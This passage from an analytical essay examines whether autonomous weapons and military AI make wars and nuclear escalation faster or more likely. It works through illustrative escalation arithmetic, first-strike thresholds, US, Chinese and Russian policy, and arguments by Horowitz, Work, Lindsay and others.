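An illustration with invented numbers separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. Suppose that people need 120 seconds to notice a clash and stop it, and that the machines exchange replies every 4 seconds. They will exchange 120 ÷ 4 = 30 replies before anyone intervenes. If each reply is *r* times as strong as the one before, the last is stronger than the opening shot by a factor of

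*r*^(time needed to intervene ÷ time between replies).

If each reply is 10% stronger than the last, *r* is 1.1, and after 30 replies in two minutes the fighting is about 17 times as violent as it was at the start (1.1³⁰). If each reply is 10% weaker, *r* is 0.9 and the fighting falls to about 4% of its original level in the same time. At one reply a minute, only two replies happen before people step in, so even the growing exchange reaches just 1.21 times its original level.

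| Each reply, compared with the last | A reply every 4 seconds (30 replies) | Every 20 seconds (6 replies) | Every minute (2 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% stronger | 17.4 | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| 2% stronger | 1.81 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% weaker | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Machine speed makes a spiral run further before people can intervene, but only if the rules of response create a spiral. If each reply is weaker than the last, faster machines end the fight sooner. If each reply is stronger, a small change in the rule can matter more than a large change in human reaction time. If people could intervene in one minute instead of two, the 10% spiral would still reach about 4.2 times its original strength. Cutting the growth from 10% to 2% would hold it to 1.8 times, even if people still took two minutes.

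Ordering the software never to fire back harder than the enemy fired keeps the exchange level only if both sides count correctly. If each side's sensors overcount the incoming drones by 10%, perhaps because they mistake interceptors for attackers, two programs that both follow this rule will still produce the 17-fold spiral. Engineers on either side who checked the rule would find nothing wrong with it. Altmann and Sauer do not specify how strongly their swarms reply, but each side in their scenario is under pressure to use its weapons before losing them, which is a reason to expect the replies to grow.

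Ammunition limits how long the swarms can keep fighting. If the opening shot uses up one drone, the 10% spiral uses up about 182 in two minutes, so the two swarms over the strait would be nearly exhausted by the time people intervened. The exchange can become a larger war only if it draws in other forces, such as the frigate, coastal missiles and air bases. A flash war therefore requires governments either to have authorised automatic fire across several kinds of weapon or to join in themselves once they see the damage.

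Altmann and Sauer concede that their mechanism also requires both sides to have autonomous weapons. If the weapons are as cheap as the 2015 letter predicted, more pairs of states will meet that condition. By the count that Altmann and Sauer use, the number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016, which raised the number of possible pairs from one to 45. However, those drones had human pilots, and most of the 45 pairs were not rivals.

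### When fear of attack makes striking first pay

A government that keeps full control of its weapons may still attack because it fears being attacked. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, analysed this fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Horowitz and colleagues cite his argument that a balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

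Some algebra in the spirit of Schelling's analysis shows how much fear it takes. Let *P* be what peace is worth to a state, *F* what striking first is worth and *S* what being struck first is worth. Let *p* be the state's own estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if it waits. Waiting brings peace with probability 1 − *p* and a blow with probability *p*, so on average it is worth (1 − *p*)*P* + *pS*. Striking first is worth *F*. Waiting is the better choice as long as

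(1 − *p*)*P* + *pS* > *F*, which rearranges to *p* < (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*).

The top of the fraction is what the state gives up by starting a war, and the bottom is what it loses if the enemy starts one. If peace is worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck first −100, the state will attack when it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 20%, even though both kinds of war are worse than peace. If swarms make surprise easier and improve the value of striking first from −20 to −10, that threshold falls to 10%. If the enemy has the same swarms, being struck first also gets worse, and if its value drops to −200, the threshold falls to 5%.

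Two states could cross this threshold without either becoming more hostile. Suppose each puts the chance that the other will attack at 12%. Both wait while the threshold for striking first is 20%, but both strike once it falls to 10%. Each can also work out that the other's threshold has fallen, which is a reason to raise its estimate above 12%. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

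The formula has no term for time, so speed can matter only through its effect on the numbers that go into it. A faster attack destroys more before the victim can respond, which makes striking first more attractive and being struck first worse. Speed also affects the estimate of the enemy's intentions. Suppose that an alarm raises the estimated chance of attack to 30%, and that ten minutes of checking would bring it down to 2%. A state whose forces can survive for ten minutes will check and then wait, but one that expects to lose them within seconds has to act on the 30% estimate. Altmann and Sauer emphasize this lost time because checking prevented disaster when there were false alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War.

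The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that Horowitz also sees a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces, because a country fighting at machine speed can win faster but also lose faster. Laird expects the fear of sudden defeat to push a state to strike first rather than fight later from a much weaker position. During a war, the same fear would push the losing side to escalate, possibly to nuclear weapons.

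This argument depends on the first strike disarming the enemy. If the attacker's losses from retaliation were nearly as bad as those from being struck first, say −90 against −100, the limit would be 90% and fear would almost never justify an attack. The algebra also includes only two choices, whereas a real government could move its aircraft, recall its swarm or telephone the other capital. History gives some reason for doubt too. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". Reiter wrote about slower weapons, so his article does not refute the argument, but anyone who expects preemptive wars to become common has to explain why autonomous weapons would tempt governments to strike first more than earlier forces capable of surprise attack did.

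### A lower political price for attacking

States may also attack with autonomous weapons because they have less to lose by doing so, whether or not they are afraid. Altmann and Sauer give three reasons. Unmanned weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, a point the 2015 letter made in passing, and Altmann and Sauer expect this to matter most in democracies. Small drones can be cheap enough to throw away. And a swarm is hard to defend against, because it can come from many directions at once and keep going after losing some drones. Each drone might carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a political leader or damage a radar. Altmann and Sauer admit that none of these reasons is new on its own, but they think the combination would give states a strong incentive to attack first.

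Leys doubts that the result would be more dangerous overall. He imagines an autonomous American aircraft ramming a Chinese drone that has come too close to a piloted fighter. Both governments protest and send more unmanned patrols, but neither has a dead pilot to avenge. He compares the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted public reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous".

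This is a good objection as long as only machines are lost, which in the strait crisis is true until the frigate burns. It also shows that the argument about political consequences depends on leaders holding back mainly to protect their own forces. A government that holds back because it fears retaliation against its cities gains little from unmanned aircraft.

### From conventional attacks to nuclear weapons

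A conventional attack could lead to nuclear war if the victim thought its nuclear forces were the target. Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because they are hard to find and track for long enough to hit. Horowitz and colleagues argue that machine learning could help locate them by sifting large amounts of data, and that autonomous vessels could follow submarines. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a swarm of small drones could attack the exposed parts of a nuclear force, including antennas, sensors and air intakes, so it might not need to destroy a missile.

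The technical case is weakest for submarines. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out both sides of the dispute. Sceptics say that sensors small enough for drones are unlikely to detect a deeply submerged submarine, that batteries limit the drones' range, and that the ocean is so large that even big swarms would have a negligible chance of success. John Gower, a British rear admiral, thinks a fairly even spread of sensors might be enough for a workable search of the open ocean. Drones could also wait at the narrow passages that submarines use after leaving port, but drones with the range to follow a submarine from there are currently too slow.

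Johnson argues that believing a disarming attack was possible would be destabilizing, even if such an attack were technically impossible. Altmann and Sauer agree that the mere possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. This fear could plausibly increase mistrust, which can speed up an arms race, but it is a less convincing explanation of why a government would use nuclear weapons. The government would have to believe it was about to lose its means of retaliation, and its own admirals could raise the sceptics' points about submarines.

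Laird's scenario for RAND illustrates inadvertent escalation. It is set in the Baltic around 2030, where NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force. NATO swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO sees this as an ordinary step in a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same air defence and command networks, so Moscow could see the attacks as the start of an attempt to disarm it and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can.

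The scenario depends on Russia using the same systems for conventional and nuclear war, and on Russian leaders assuming the worst about NATO's aims. Laird thinks they would because they already see American precision weapons as a threat to their nuclear forces. The autonomy of the swarms matters less, because cruise missiles aimed at the same command posts would cause the same fear, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge when they trace the problem to the precision weapons of the 1990s. Swarms would add to that fear by making such attacks faster and harder to stop.

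This kind of nuclear escalation is more likely when one side is losing, whereas the danger of a flash war, an uncontrolled exchange between machines, is greatest when rivals are well matched. Because Russia's budget is tight, Laird expects it to rely on nuclear arms and very fast missiles rather than match American autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues likewise expect a state that falls behind in conventional automation to rely more on nuclear weapons. Laird notes that acting faster than a nuclear-armed state can decide is different from doing so against Iraq or Serbia.

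### Pressure to delegate or to launch on warning

A state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack can try to make them respond sooner. It can launch on warning, firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Altmann and Sauer recall that missiles with several warheads increased the pressure to do this during the Cold War. The state can also delegate the authority to launch, so that killing its leaders or cutting their communications does not prevent retaliation.

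The Soviet Union prepared to automate parts of nuclear retaliation decades before modern artificial intelligence. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a Cold War system called Perimeter. Exactly how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it are still disputed. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it notified the General Staff and checked for a response. If none came, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that transmitted the order to strike the United States. A state with something like Perimeter has less reason to launch in a hurry, because it expects to retaliate even if its leaders are dead. But it also accepts the risk that the system will detect an attack that has not happened and get no response from the people it notifies.

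Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most doubt their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Autonomous conventional weapons would add to the danger by increasing those doubts, but only if leaders take the threat from such weapons seriously and prefer automation to safer remedies, such as building more submarines or hiding their launchers better. Horowitz admits that the use of AI in nuclear systems is too new for there to be evidence yet of its effect on nuclear stability. Perimeter shows that one nuclear power thought it worth preparing to accept the risks of automation for surer retaliation, but not how many would do so today.

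The safety of launching on warning depends on how reliable the warning is. Horowitz points out that there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones. An enemy or a third party might also deceive it. And if officers came to trust it completely, their governments might remove some or all of the people who check its alarms.

Leaders can lose effective control without delegating anything. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history of a "flash war" in which American and Chinese leaders themselves authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards even the people who gave the orders are not completely sure what caused the war. The story is invented, but it illustrates a gap in official promises. According to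 Horowitz, France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning would keep that promise by making the decision himself, even if the computer were his only source of information.

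## The military case for matching a rival's speed

Many people who plan and equip armed forces accept that automated exchanges could escalate out of control, but worry more about being slower than the enemy. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made their case in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech at the Center for a New American Security. He said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but made an exception for forces under attack "at machine speeds", which he said need a machine to protect them.

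Most of Work's examples were easy cases. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, so it often decides on its own not to fire. In cyber defence, a person cannot keep up with a determined attacker. In electronic warfare, aircrews who met an unfamiliar signal used to report it after the flight and wait for engineers to devise a response. Work described two research programmes that aimed to find a response during the flight.

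In 2016 he was stricter. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* quotes him as saying, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," except for things faster than human reaction time, "like cyber or electronic warfare". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports that he wanted to speed up human control of forces, not replace it. His model was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat both grandmasters and machines. But a ship's crew may not have the time to think that chess players have between moves.

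The problem with Work's exception is that the attacker controls its scope. If an enemy fields faster missiles, more decisions have to be made too quickly for people, and machines gain authority without any change in US policy. Work also expected authoritarian rivals to automate further than the United States. He argued that such regimes see people as the weak link and would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", as Soviet planners had when they designed a system to find and strike targets. He thought the initiative of American troops would more than offset any advantage this gave rivals, at least at first.

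### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, took the argument much further. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their article "On Hyperwar", in the US Naval Institute's magazine Proceedings. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, defines hyperwar as conflict with almost no human decisions in the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its opponent has responded to the last move. In a hyperwar, people would set broad goals and machines would make thousands of decisions without further human input.

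Husain and Allen's argument is as much about coordination as reaction time. A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger at the point of attack and leaves before reinforcements arrive. Human staffs need time to choose the place and bring every unit there at once, while software might do this almost instantly and then repeat it elsewhere. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, concludes that a small force under AI control could "always" outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one at critical points, because an enemy that decides more slowly would be unable to respond.

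"Always" is too strong for the evidence. Husain stresses Azerbaijan's success against Armenian forces with Turkish TB2 drones, but by his own account pilots controlled them from hundreds of miles away. The drones showed what cheap aircraft with long endurance can do, but their success is very little evidence for removing people from decisions. He also cites a 2020 contest in which an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. Fractions of a second count in a dogfight, so this is about the most favourable test of speed there is. Husain's company worked on AI for air combat, which gave him a commercial interest in the conclusion.

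Speed could still force governments to adopt autonomous weapons even if they would rather wait. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Military's Smartest Toys?*, Michael Carl Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich, discusses a forecast that one machine-piloted fighter could destroy a whole fleet of crewed aircraft. He argues that if the forecast were even partly accurate, advanced air forces could not do without machine-piloted fighters for long, however serious their misgivings. He thinks a gradual shift towards autonomy is more likely than a sudden one.

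Some Chinese military writers expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which human thinking can no longer keep pace with combat. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language sources, suggests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) may be less averse than the United States to taking people out of the loop. But she attributes the idea only to "certain" thinkers, and she found no formal PLA strategy for AI at the time. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* describes other strategists whose view is closer to Work's. They expect the side that best combines human creativity with machine calculation to have the advantage.

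The resemblance arose because each side was watching the other. Kania found that the PLA had studied American plans carefully and feared falling a generation behind, and Work cited Chinese investment in robotics as a reason for the United States to hurry. Scharre, who also speaks of a battlefield singularity, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that armed forces do not necessarily want to remove humans, but that competition pushes them to do so.

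### A hundred drones in a minute

The case for delegation is strongest when many targets arrive together. Suppose 100 drones will reach a base within 60 seconds, and an operator needs 10 seconds to examine each one and approve a shot. One operator can approve shots at 6 drones in that time, and the other 94 get through. Approving shots at all 100 would take 17 operators, even if they never paused and never picked the same drone twice.

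Even that assumes the weapons fire instantly. If launching takes 6 seconds, as it did for the Rapier batteries, each operator has time for only 5 approvals and the base needs 20 operators. If the enemy sends 200 drones, the base needs 40. A large warship might find that many trained people, but a platoon could not, and the enemy can probably buy another hundred drones more easily than the base can keep another 20 operators on duty day and night.

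Quicker approvals reduce the number of operators needed. At one second each, two operators could approve all 100 drones in the original minute, but they would do little more than press a button whenever the computer prompted them. They would nominally be in the loop but would have no time to catch a mistake.

Approving targets in groups keeps more of the human decision. If software sorts the 100 drones into five groups of 20, one operator can approve all five in 50 seconds. The operator then has half a second per drone and has to trust that every object in the group belongs there. If each object in a group has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly labeled a hostile drone, a group of 20 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one error, such as a flock of birds or a friendly helicopter.

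A commander can also decide in advance, by authorising the guns to fire at small, low-flying aircraft within a set area for the next ten minutes. Nobody then has to approve anything during the attack, but the commander has to decide before knowing what will enter the area. A drone flying at 50 metres per second crosses a 2 km area in 40 seconds and a 5 km area in 100. The larger area gives the guns more time to protect the people inside it, but it is also more likely to contain a road or somebody else's aircraft.

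Another possibility is to let the machine shoot at the obvious targets and refer the doubtful ones to human operators. If 90 objects are clearly drones and 10 are uncertain, two operators can examine those 10. This seems the best use of their limited attention, but it fails when the software rates a wrong identification as certain, because nobody checks the objects it doesn't refer.

The arithmetic is therefore a good argument for automatic defence of a base against a mass of unmanned attackers, but a much weaker one for autonomous attack. If a drone takes an hour to reach a fuel depot, someone has plenty of time to approve the depot as a target. Autonomy on such missions addresses problems with the radio link rather than human reaction time. The usual reason given is that jamming may cut the link, and Haas adds that the transmissions needed to keep a person in control can give away an aircraft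 deep in enemy territory.

### Whether a fast defence deters

Work's larger claim was that these capabilities would prevent wars through "deterrence by denial", in which an enemy holds back mainly because it expects its attack to fail, rather than because it fears punishment. The algebra of surprise attack partly supports this. In the earlier example, a state strikes once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 20%. If its rival's defences lower the value of striking first from −20 to −60, that threshold rises to 60%. A defence that could stop only six drones in a hundred would barely raise the threshold.

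Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green think that automation in nuclear operations could give leaders more time to decide by processing information faster, though they also warn about machine-speed conflict.

But a defence can protect an aggressor from retaliation as well as a victim from attack. Suppose your neighbour has 100 drones and you have a system that can shoot down 40. If the neighbour strikes first, 60 get through. If you strike first and destroy 60 of the neighbour's drones on the ground, you can shoot down all 40 that are left. The neighbour can see that your system works better if you attack first, so its best response may be to build more drones or to strike before you do.

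Work's own historical example had both defensive and offensive uses. He credited a 1977 demonstration called Assault Breaker with convincing the Soviet general staff that conventional guided weapons could stop its armies as effectively as tactical nuclear ones. That may well have deterred an invasion, but Assault Breaker was a way of striking Soviet forces far behind the front, and precision strike of this kind later made nuclear powers fear for their retaliatory forces. Work also planned to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage". A rival that knows something is hidden, but not what it is, has reason to assume it is offensive.

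Haas also warns that autonomous weapons may be easy to destroy at their bases but very hard to find once they are operating. In a crisis, each side would then want to activate its own weapons early and hit the other's before they left their bases. He acknowledges that fear of losing control might make both sides more careful, and that advocates can argue that the weapons reduce vulnerabilities. Where nuclear weapons are involved, he puts the burden of proof on the advocates.

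The claim about stability is therefore most convincing for short-range defences that protect the forces a state would retaliate with. A gun fixed beside a hangar helps more aircraft survive a first strike but is little help in launching one. The claim is less convincing for a system that travels with an invading army, even if it uses the same radar and software.

### What governments permit

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve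 most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive exempts some supervised defences from the senior review, including those that protect crewed ships and bases from saturation attacks by firing at objects, not people. This exemption already covers the defence needed against the hundred drones. But some weapons outside it can also run without a person. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*, some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require it. A government that thought it was losing could change those rules much faster than it could build a new weapon.

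Pressure in Washington now favours speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy whose declared aim is military "dominance". The strategy describes the change as "a race", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On 5 June President Trump ordered Directive 3000.09 updated by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision might cut testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 rules remained in force.

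On 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. His memo sped up approval of equipment but did not change the rules for operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan, with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners received near-term deadlines two months after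 the announcement.

China's diplomats have proposed banning some autonomous weapons, but their definition is narrow. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, they defined an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, has no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording suggests, a drone swarm with an off switch would be acceptable. It is less clear what the PLA would do in a war. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said in *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. *How AI is changing warfare* also suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making might hold back its use of AI to support commanders, which does not fit well with Work's expectation that authoritarian states would automate first.

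Russia's delegation has accepted that people should keep control of weapons, but it opposes a new treaty and wants each state to choose the form of that control. Its generals have been more ambitious. Work quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, as saying that Russia might soon create "a fully roboticized unit" able to conduct military operations independently. Gerasimov did not say who would authorise such a unit to fire.

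## The case that faster weapons need not mean faster wars

A clash between two swarms can escalate out of control only if both governments have already authorised their software to fire. Sceptics doubt that governments will be so careless, especially with nuclear weapons. Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, explains both the sceptics' and the pessimists' reasons in his 2026 article. He thinks each side could be right at a different stage in the technology's life.

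Horowitz finds it hard to make a strong empirical claim, "or even a weak one", about how AI in nuclear systems affects stability, because there is so little evidence yet. That lack of evidence doesn't show that these systems are safe. But pessimists have had to rely on assumptions about how states behave, and Horowitz thinks some of those assumptions have generals and presidents acting against their own obvious interests.

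### Reasons to hold back

Armed forces want weapons that work, and a warning system that raises false alarms doesn't work, however fast it is. Suppose a program checks for missile launches once a minute and wrongly reports one in every million checks. With 525,600 minutes in a year, it would give a false alarm about every two years. Even with so few errors, no responsible general would let it launch missiles. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of validating such software is already a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, which covers the warning as well as the launch.

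One objection is that armed forces also run computer networks with well-known security holes. Horowitz answers that such a network works well until somebody attacks it, whereas an algorithm with poor training data can fail without an attack. The distinction is fair, but poor training data can make generals cautious only if they know about it.

Political leaders also have reason to resist automatic retaliation, because in a crisis they want to decide for themselves whether to escalate. Some strategists see an advantage in giving up that choice. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly tears out the steering wheel should win, because the other driver then has to swerve. A state facing a stronger enemy could likewise announce that any attack on its air defences would automatically trigger nuclear escalation. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this would work. A government cannot easily show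 an enemy what its software will do, so it would lose flexibility and gain little deterrence.

Not every leader loses control by automating, though, so the wish for control that leads an elected president to keep people in the loop could lead a dictator to remove them. Horowitz, like Work, thinks authoritarian rulers could turn to machines because they distrust their own people. A few loyalists could run large robotic units from a central command post, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order, including one to launch nuclear weapons.

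Militaries are also less cautious about autonomy in conventional weapons. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more of it there than in nuclear forces. This is a problem for the sceptics, because the imagined crisis in the strait begins with conventional drones. Generals who would never automate a nuclear launch might still think it prudent to authorise a hundred drones to shoot back.

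### Overconfidence, then mistrust

Horowitz models how this caution might come and go by comparing how well a technology works with how well its users think it works.

When the technology is new, users expect more of it than it can do. They stop looking for errors, and automation bias is at its worst. An everyday example is a driver who follows a phone's map off a bridge. An overconfident army might give an early-warning algorithm a job it cannot do, or take chances in a crisis because it overrates its own surveillance.

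Disappointments and accidents then destroy trust, even though the technology keeps improving. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, which probably made their army fight worse. In nuclear warning, officers at this stage may ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. People need more experience with a technology before their beliefs about it match its performance, a match Horowitz calls calibration.

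On this model, Horowitz sees the greatest risk when AI progress is neither slow nor fast, and a system is good enough to excite people but still has serious faults. Better AI therefore does not steadily raise or lower the danger. If progress is slow, armed forces can see that the systems are not ready, and if it is fast, the faults may disappear before they do much harm. He also sees some value in a little mistrust, since an officer who doubts a good missile-warning algorithm is less likely to accept its rare mistakes.

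Horowitz calls the model notional, and he notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through such a cycle. A bigger difficulty, which Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019, is that leaders will have too little data on how a decision-support system performs in a crisis to know how far to trust it. Years of accurate peacetime service could make leaders overconfident while they believed their trust was well calibrated. If rivals keep replacing their software, as Leys expects, experience with one version will also be a poor guide to the next.

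### States that can afford to wait

A state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason, in Horowitz's view, to take dangerous risks with automation. The first-strike threshold gives a sense of how much that confidence could matter. In the earlier example, peace was worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck first −100, which put the threshold at 20%. If surviving forces limit the loss from being struck first to −25, the threshold becomes

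(0 − (−20)) / (0 − (−25)) = 20 / 25 = 80%.

The alarm that raised the estimated chance of attack to 30% would no longer be a reason to strike, even though the enemy's weapons are just as fast as before.

The figure of −25 fits conventional forces best. An air force whose shelters hold can fight on, so it loses less from a first strike. Missile submarines instead give the enemy a reason not to strike, which lowers the state's estimate of the chance of attack, which it compares with its threshold. They do not protect cities, so a state that has them might still lose nearly everything in a nuclear strike.

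A disarming strike on a large nuclear power would be very hard to carry out, partly because some nuclear missiles travel on trucks. Horowitz and colleagues report that Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who think such launchers are becoming vulnerable, assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones add to the coverage. Even if each image were analyzed instantly, a truck moving at 40 km/h would cover 16 km between passes and another 20 km during a missile's half-hour flight. Drones might follow it continuously, but only if the enemy fails to deceive them or shoot them down.

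The attacker also has to find and hit every launcher, because a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. If the attacker had an independent 95% chance of hitting each of 50 launchers, it would have only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of hitting them all.

Submarines present the same problem. Horowitz and colleagues describe how a hunter must detect a submarine, confirm what it is, fix its position and track it until an armed vessel or aircraft arrives, which can take hours or days. Underwater communications have short ranges and low data rates, so hunting drones cannot quickly share what they find. To disarm the enemy, the hunter would probably have to do all this to every submarine at almost the same time, before the attack on one alerted the rest.

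But Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation because they see their arsenals as highly vulnerable. He also admits that Russia's interest in unmanned nuclear weapons is "a large caveat" to his claim that states will avoid weapons they cannot fully control. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials feared a sudden disarming attack and worried more about missing a real one than about a false alarm, whereas American officials worried more about false alarms. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for the United States. In a crisis, a secure state's patience helps only if its less secure opponent does not act first.

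Automation could make some of these states feel safer. Much of the technology comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly, so Horowitz and colleagues think it might help weaker states catch up in conventional forces and rely less on nuclear weapons. They also note that unmanned aircraft have flown for 80 hours, twice as long as the longest crewed mission of the American B-2 bomber. A state with few nuclear bombers could keep unmanned ones in the air, where they would survive a surprise attack on their bases. But nobody would be aboard these nuclear-armed aircraft to take over if the software failed or was hacked.

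Sceptics also argue that nuclear powers have always planned for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Horowitz concedes that shared command systems complicate this argument, because a state may be sure that its missiles would survive but much less sure that its orders would reach them. Laird's Kaliningrad scenario involved a deliberate attack on such a system, but Horowitz and colleagues describe how one could also be attacked by accident. An autonomous weapon might hit part of a regional command network that is linked to the nuclear one, or a cyber program might stray into the enemy's strategic networks. The state that launched it would not have chosen that target or considered its connections, but the enemy would have no reason to believe that.

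### How automation could give leaders more time

Automation can also lengthen political decision time. For a government that wants to respond before incoming missiles land,

time to decide = missile flight time − time to detect and confirm the attack − time to send and carry out the order.

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, people need 8 minutes to detect and confirm it, and the order takes another 7. That leaves leaders 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts the other two steps to 3 and 4 minutes, they have 23. Against a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the older procedures would leave them no time, and the faster ones would leave 8 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how faster machines could allow more time for the leaders' decision, which is the step people care about most.

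Horowitz and colleagues made this argument in 2019, using an example from after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in 10 seconds, which made it easier for leaders to accept the change. But Russian missiles were reportedly programmed to return to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still have started a nuclear war.

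Faster analysis might also reassure leaders. Sensors collect far more data than human analysts can examine, and the Pentagon's Project Maven began by using AI to sort through drone video. If software can show that the enemy's forces are still in their barracks, leaders have less reason to fear that an attack is coming. An enemy who knows its preparations would be seen has less to gain from a surprise attack. Automation could also keep communications working in a war, for instance by having unmanned aircraft relay messages after satellites fail. A government that trusts its orders to get through is under less pressure to send them early.

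Leaders may not use the extra time to deliberate. Those with submarines at sea can wait to decide until after the missiles land, so a few more minutes matter less to them. The extra minutes are most useful to a state with vulnerable forces, provided that further checks can establish whether the attack is real before the missiles would arrive. But faster processing allows either more deliberation or an earlier launch, and such a state may prefer to launch earlier.

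The leaders also need information that could change their minds. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to launch a first strike may look much like one preparing to fire because it thinks an attack is coming. Getting pictures of those preparations faster does not show which it is. Analysis can also confirm existing fears. In the late Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted what their leaders already believed. The program's assessments then strengthened those beliefs, perhaps more so because many of the leaders were engineers inclined to trust numbers.

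Horowitz and colleagues add in a note that a form of automation can help when one side has it and do harm when both do. If two states each save five minutes on warning but attack five minutes sooner, neither government gains time, and people have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

### Judgement and institutions

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay questions whether machines can speed up war as a whole. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Recent AI systems automate prediction, which here means filling in missing information, such as what a photograph shows or where a rocket will land. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth. A weather program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

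The same division applies over the strait. Software might estimate a 70% chance that the turning drones are attacking. Whether that justifies firing depends on how bad losing the swarm would be compared with starting an unwanted war. No sensor can measure that, and ministers, commanders and allies may disagree about it for days.

Lindsay argues that easier prediction creates more work for people, who must choose what to predict, supply reliable data and decide what to do with the answer. Companies can do this because they have stable rules and many repeated cases to learn from, whereas wars are rare and each differs from the last. He therefore expects armed forces that use more AI to depend more on people. He also points out that machine learning works best when what it has learned about changes slowly, so if AI did speed up war, it would make its own training out of date.

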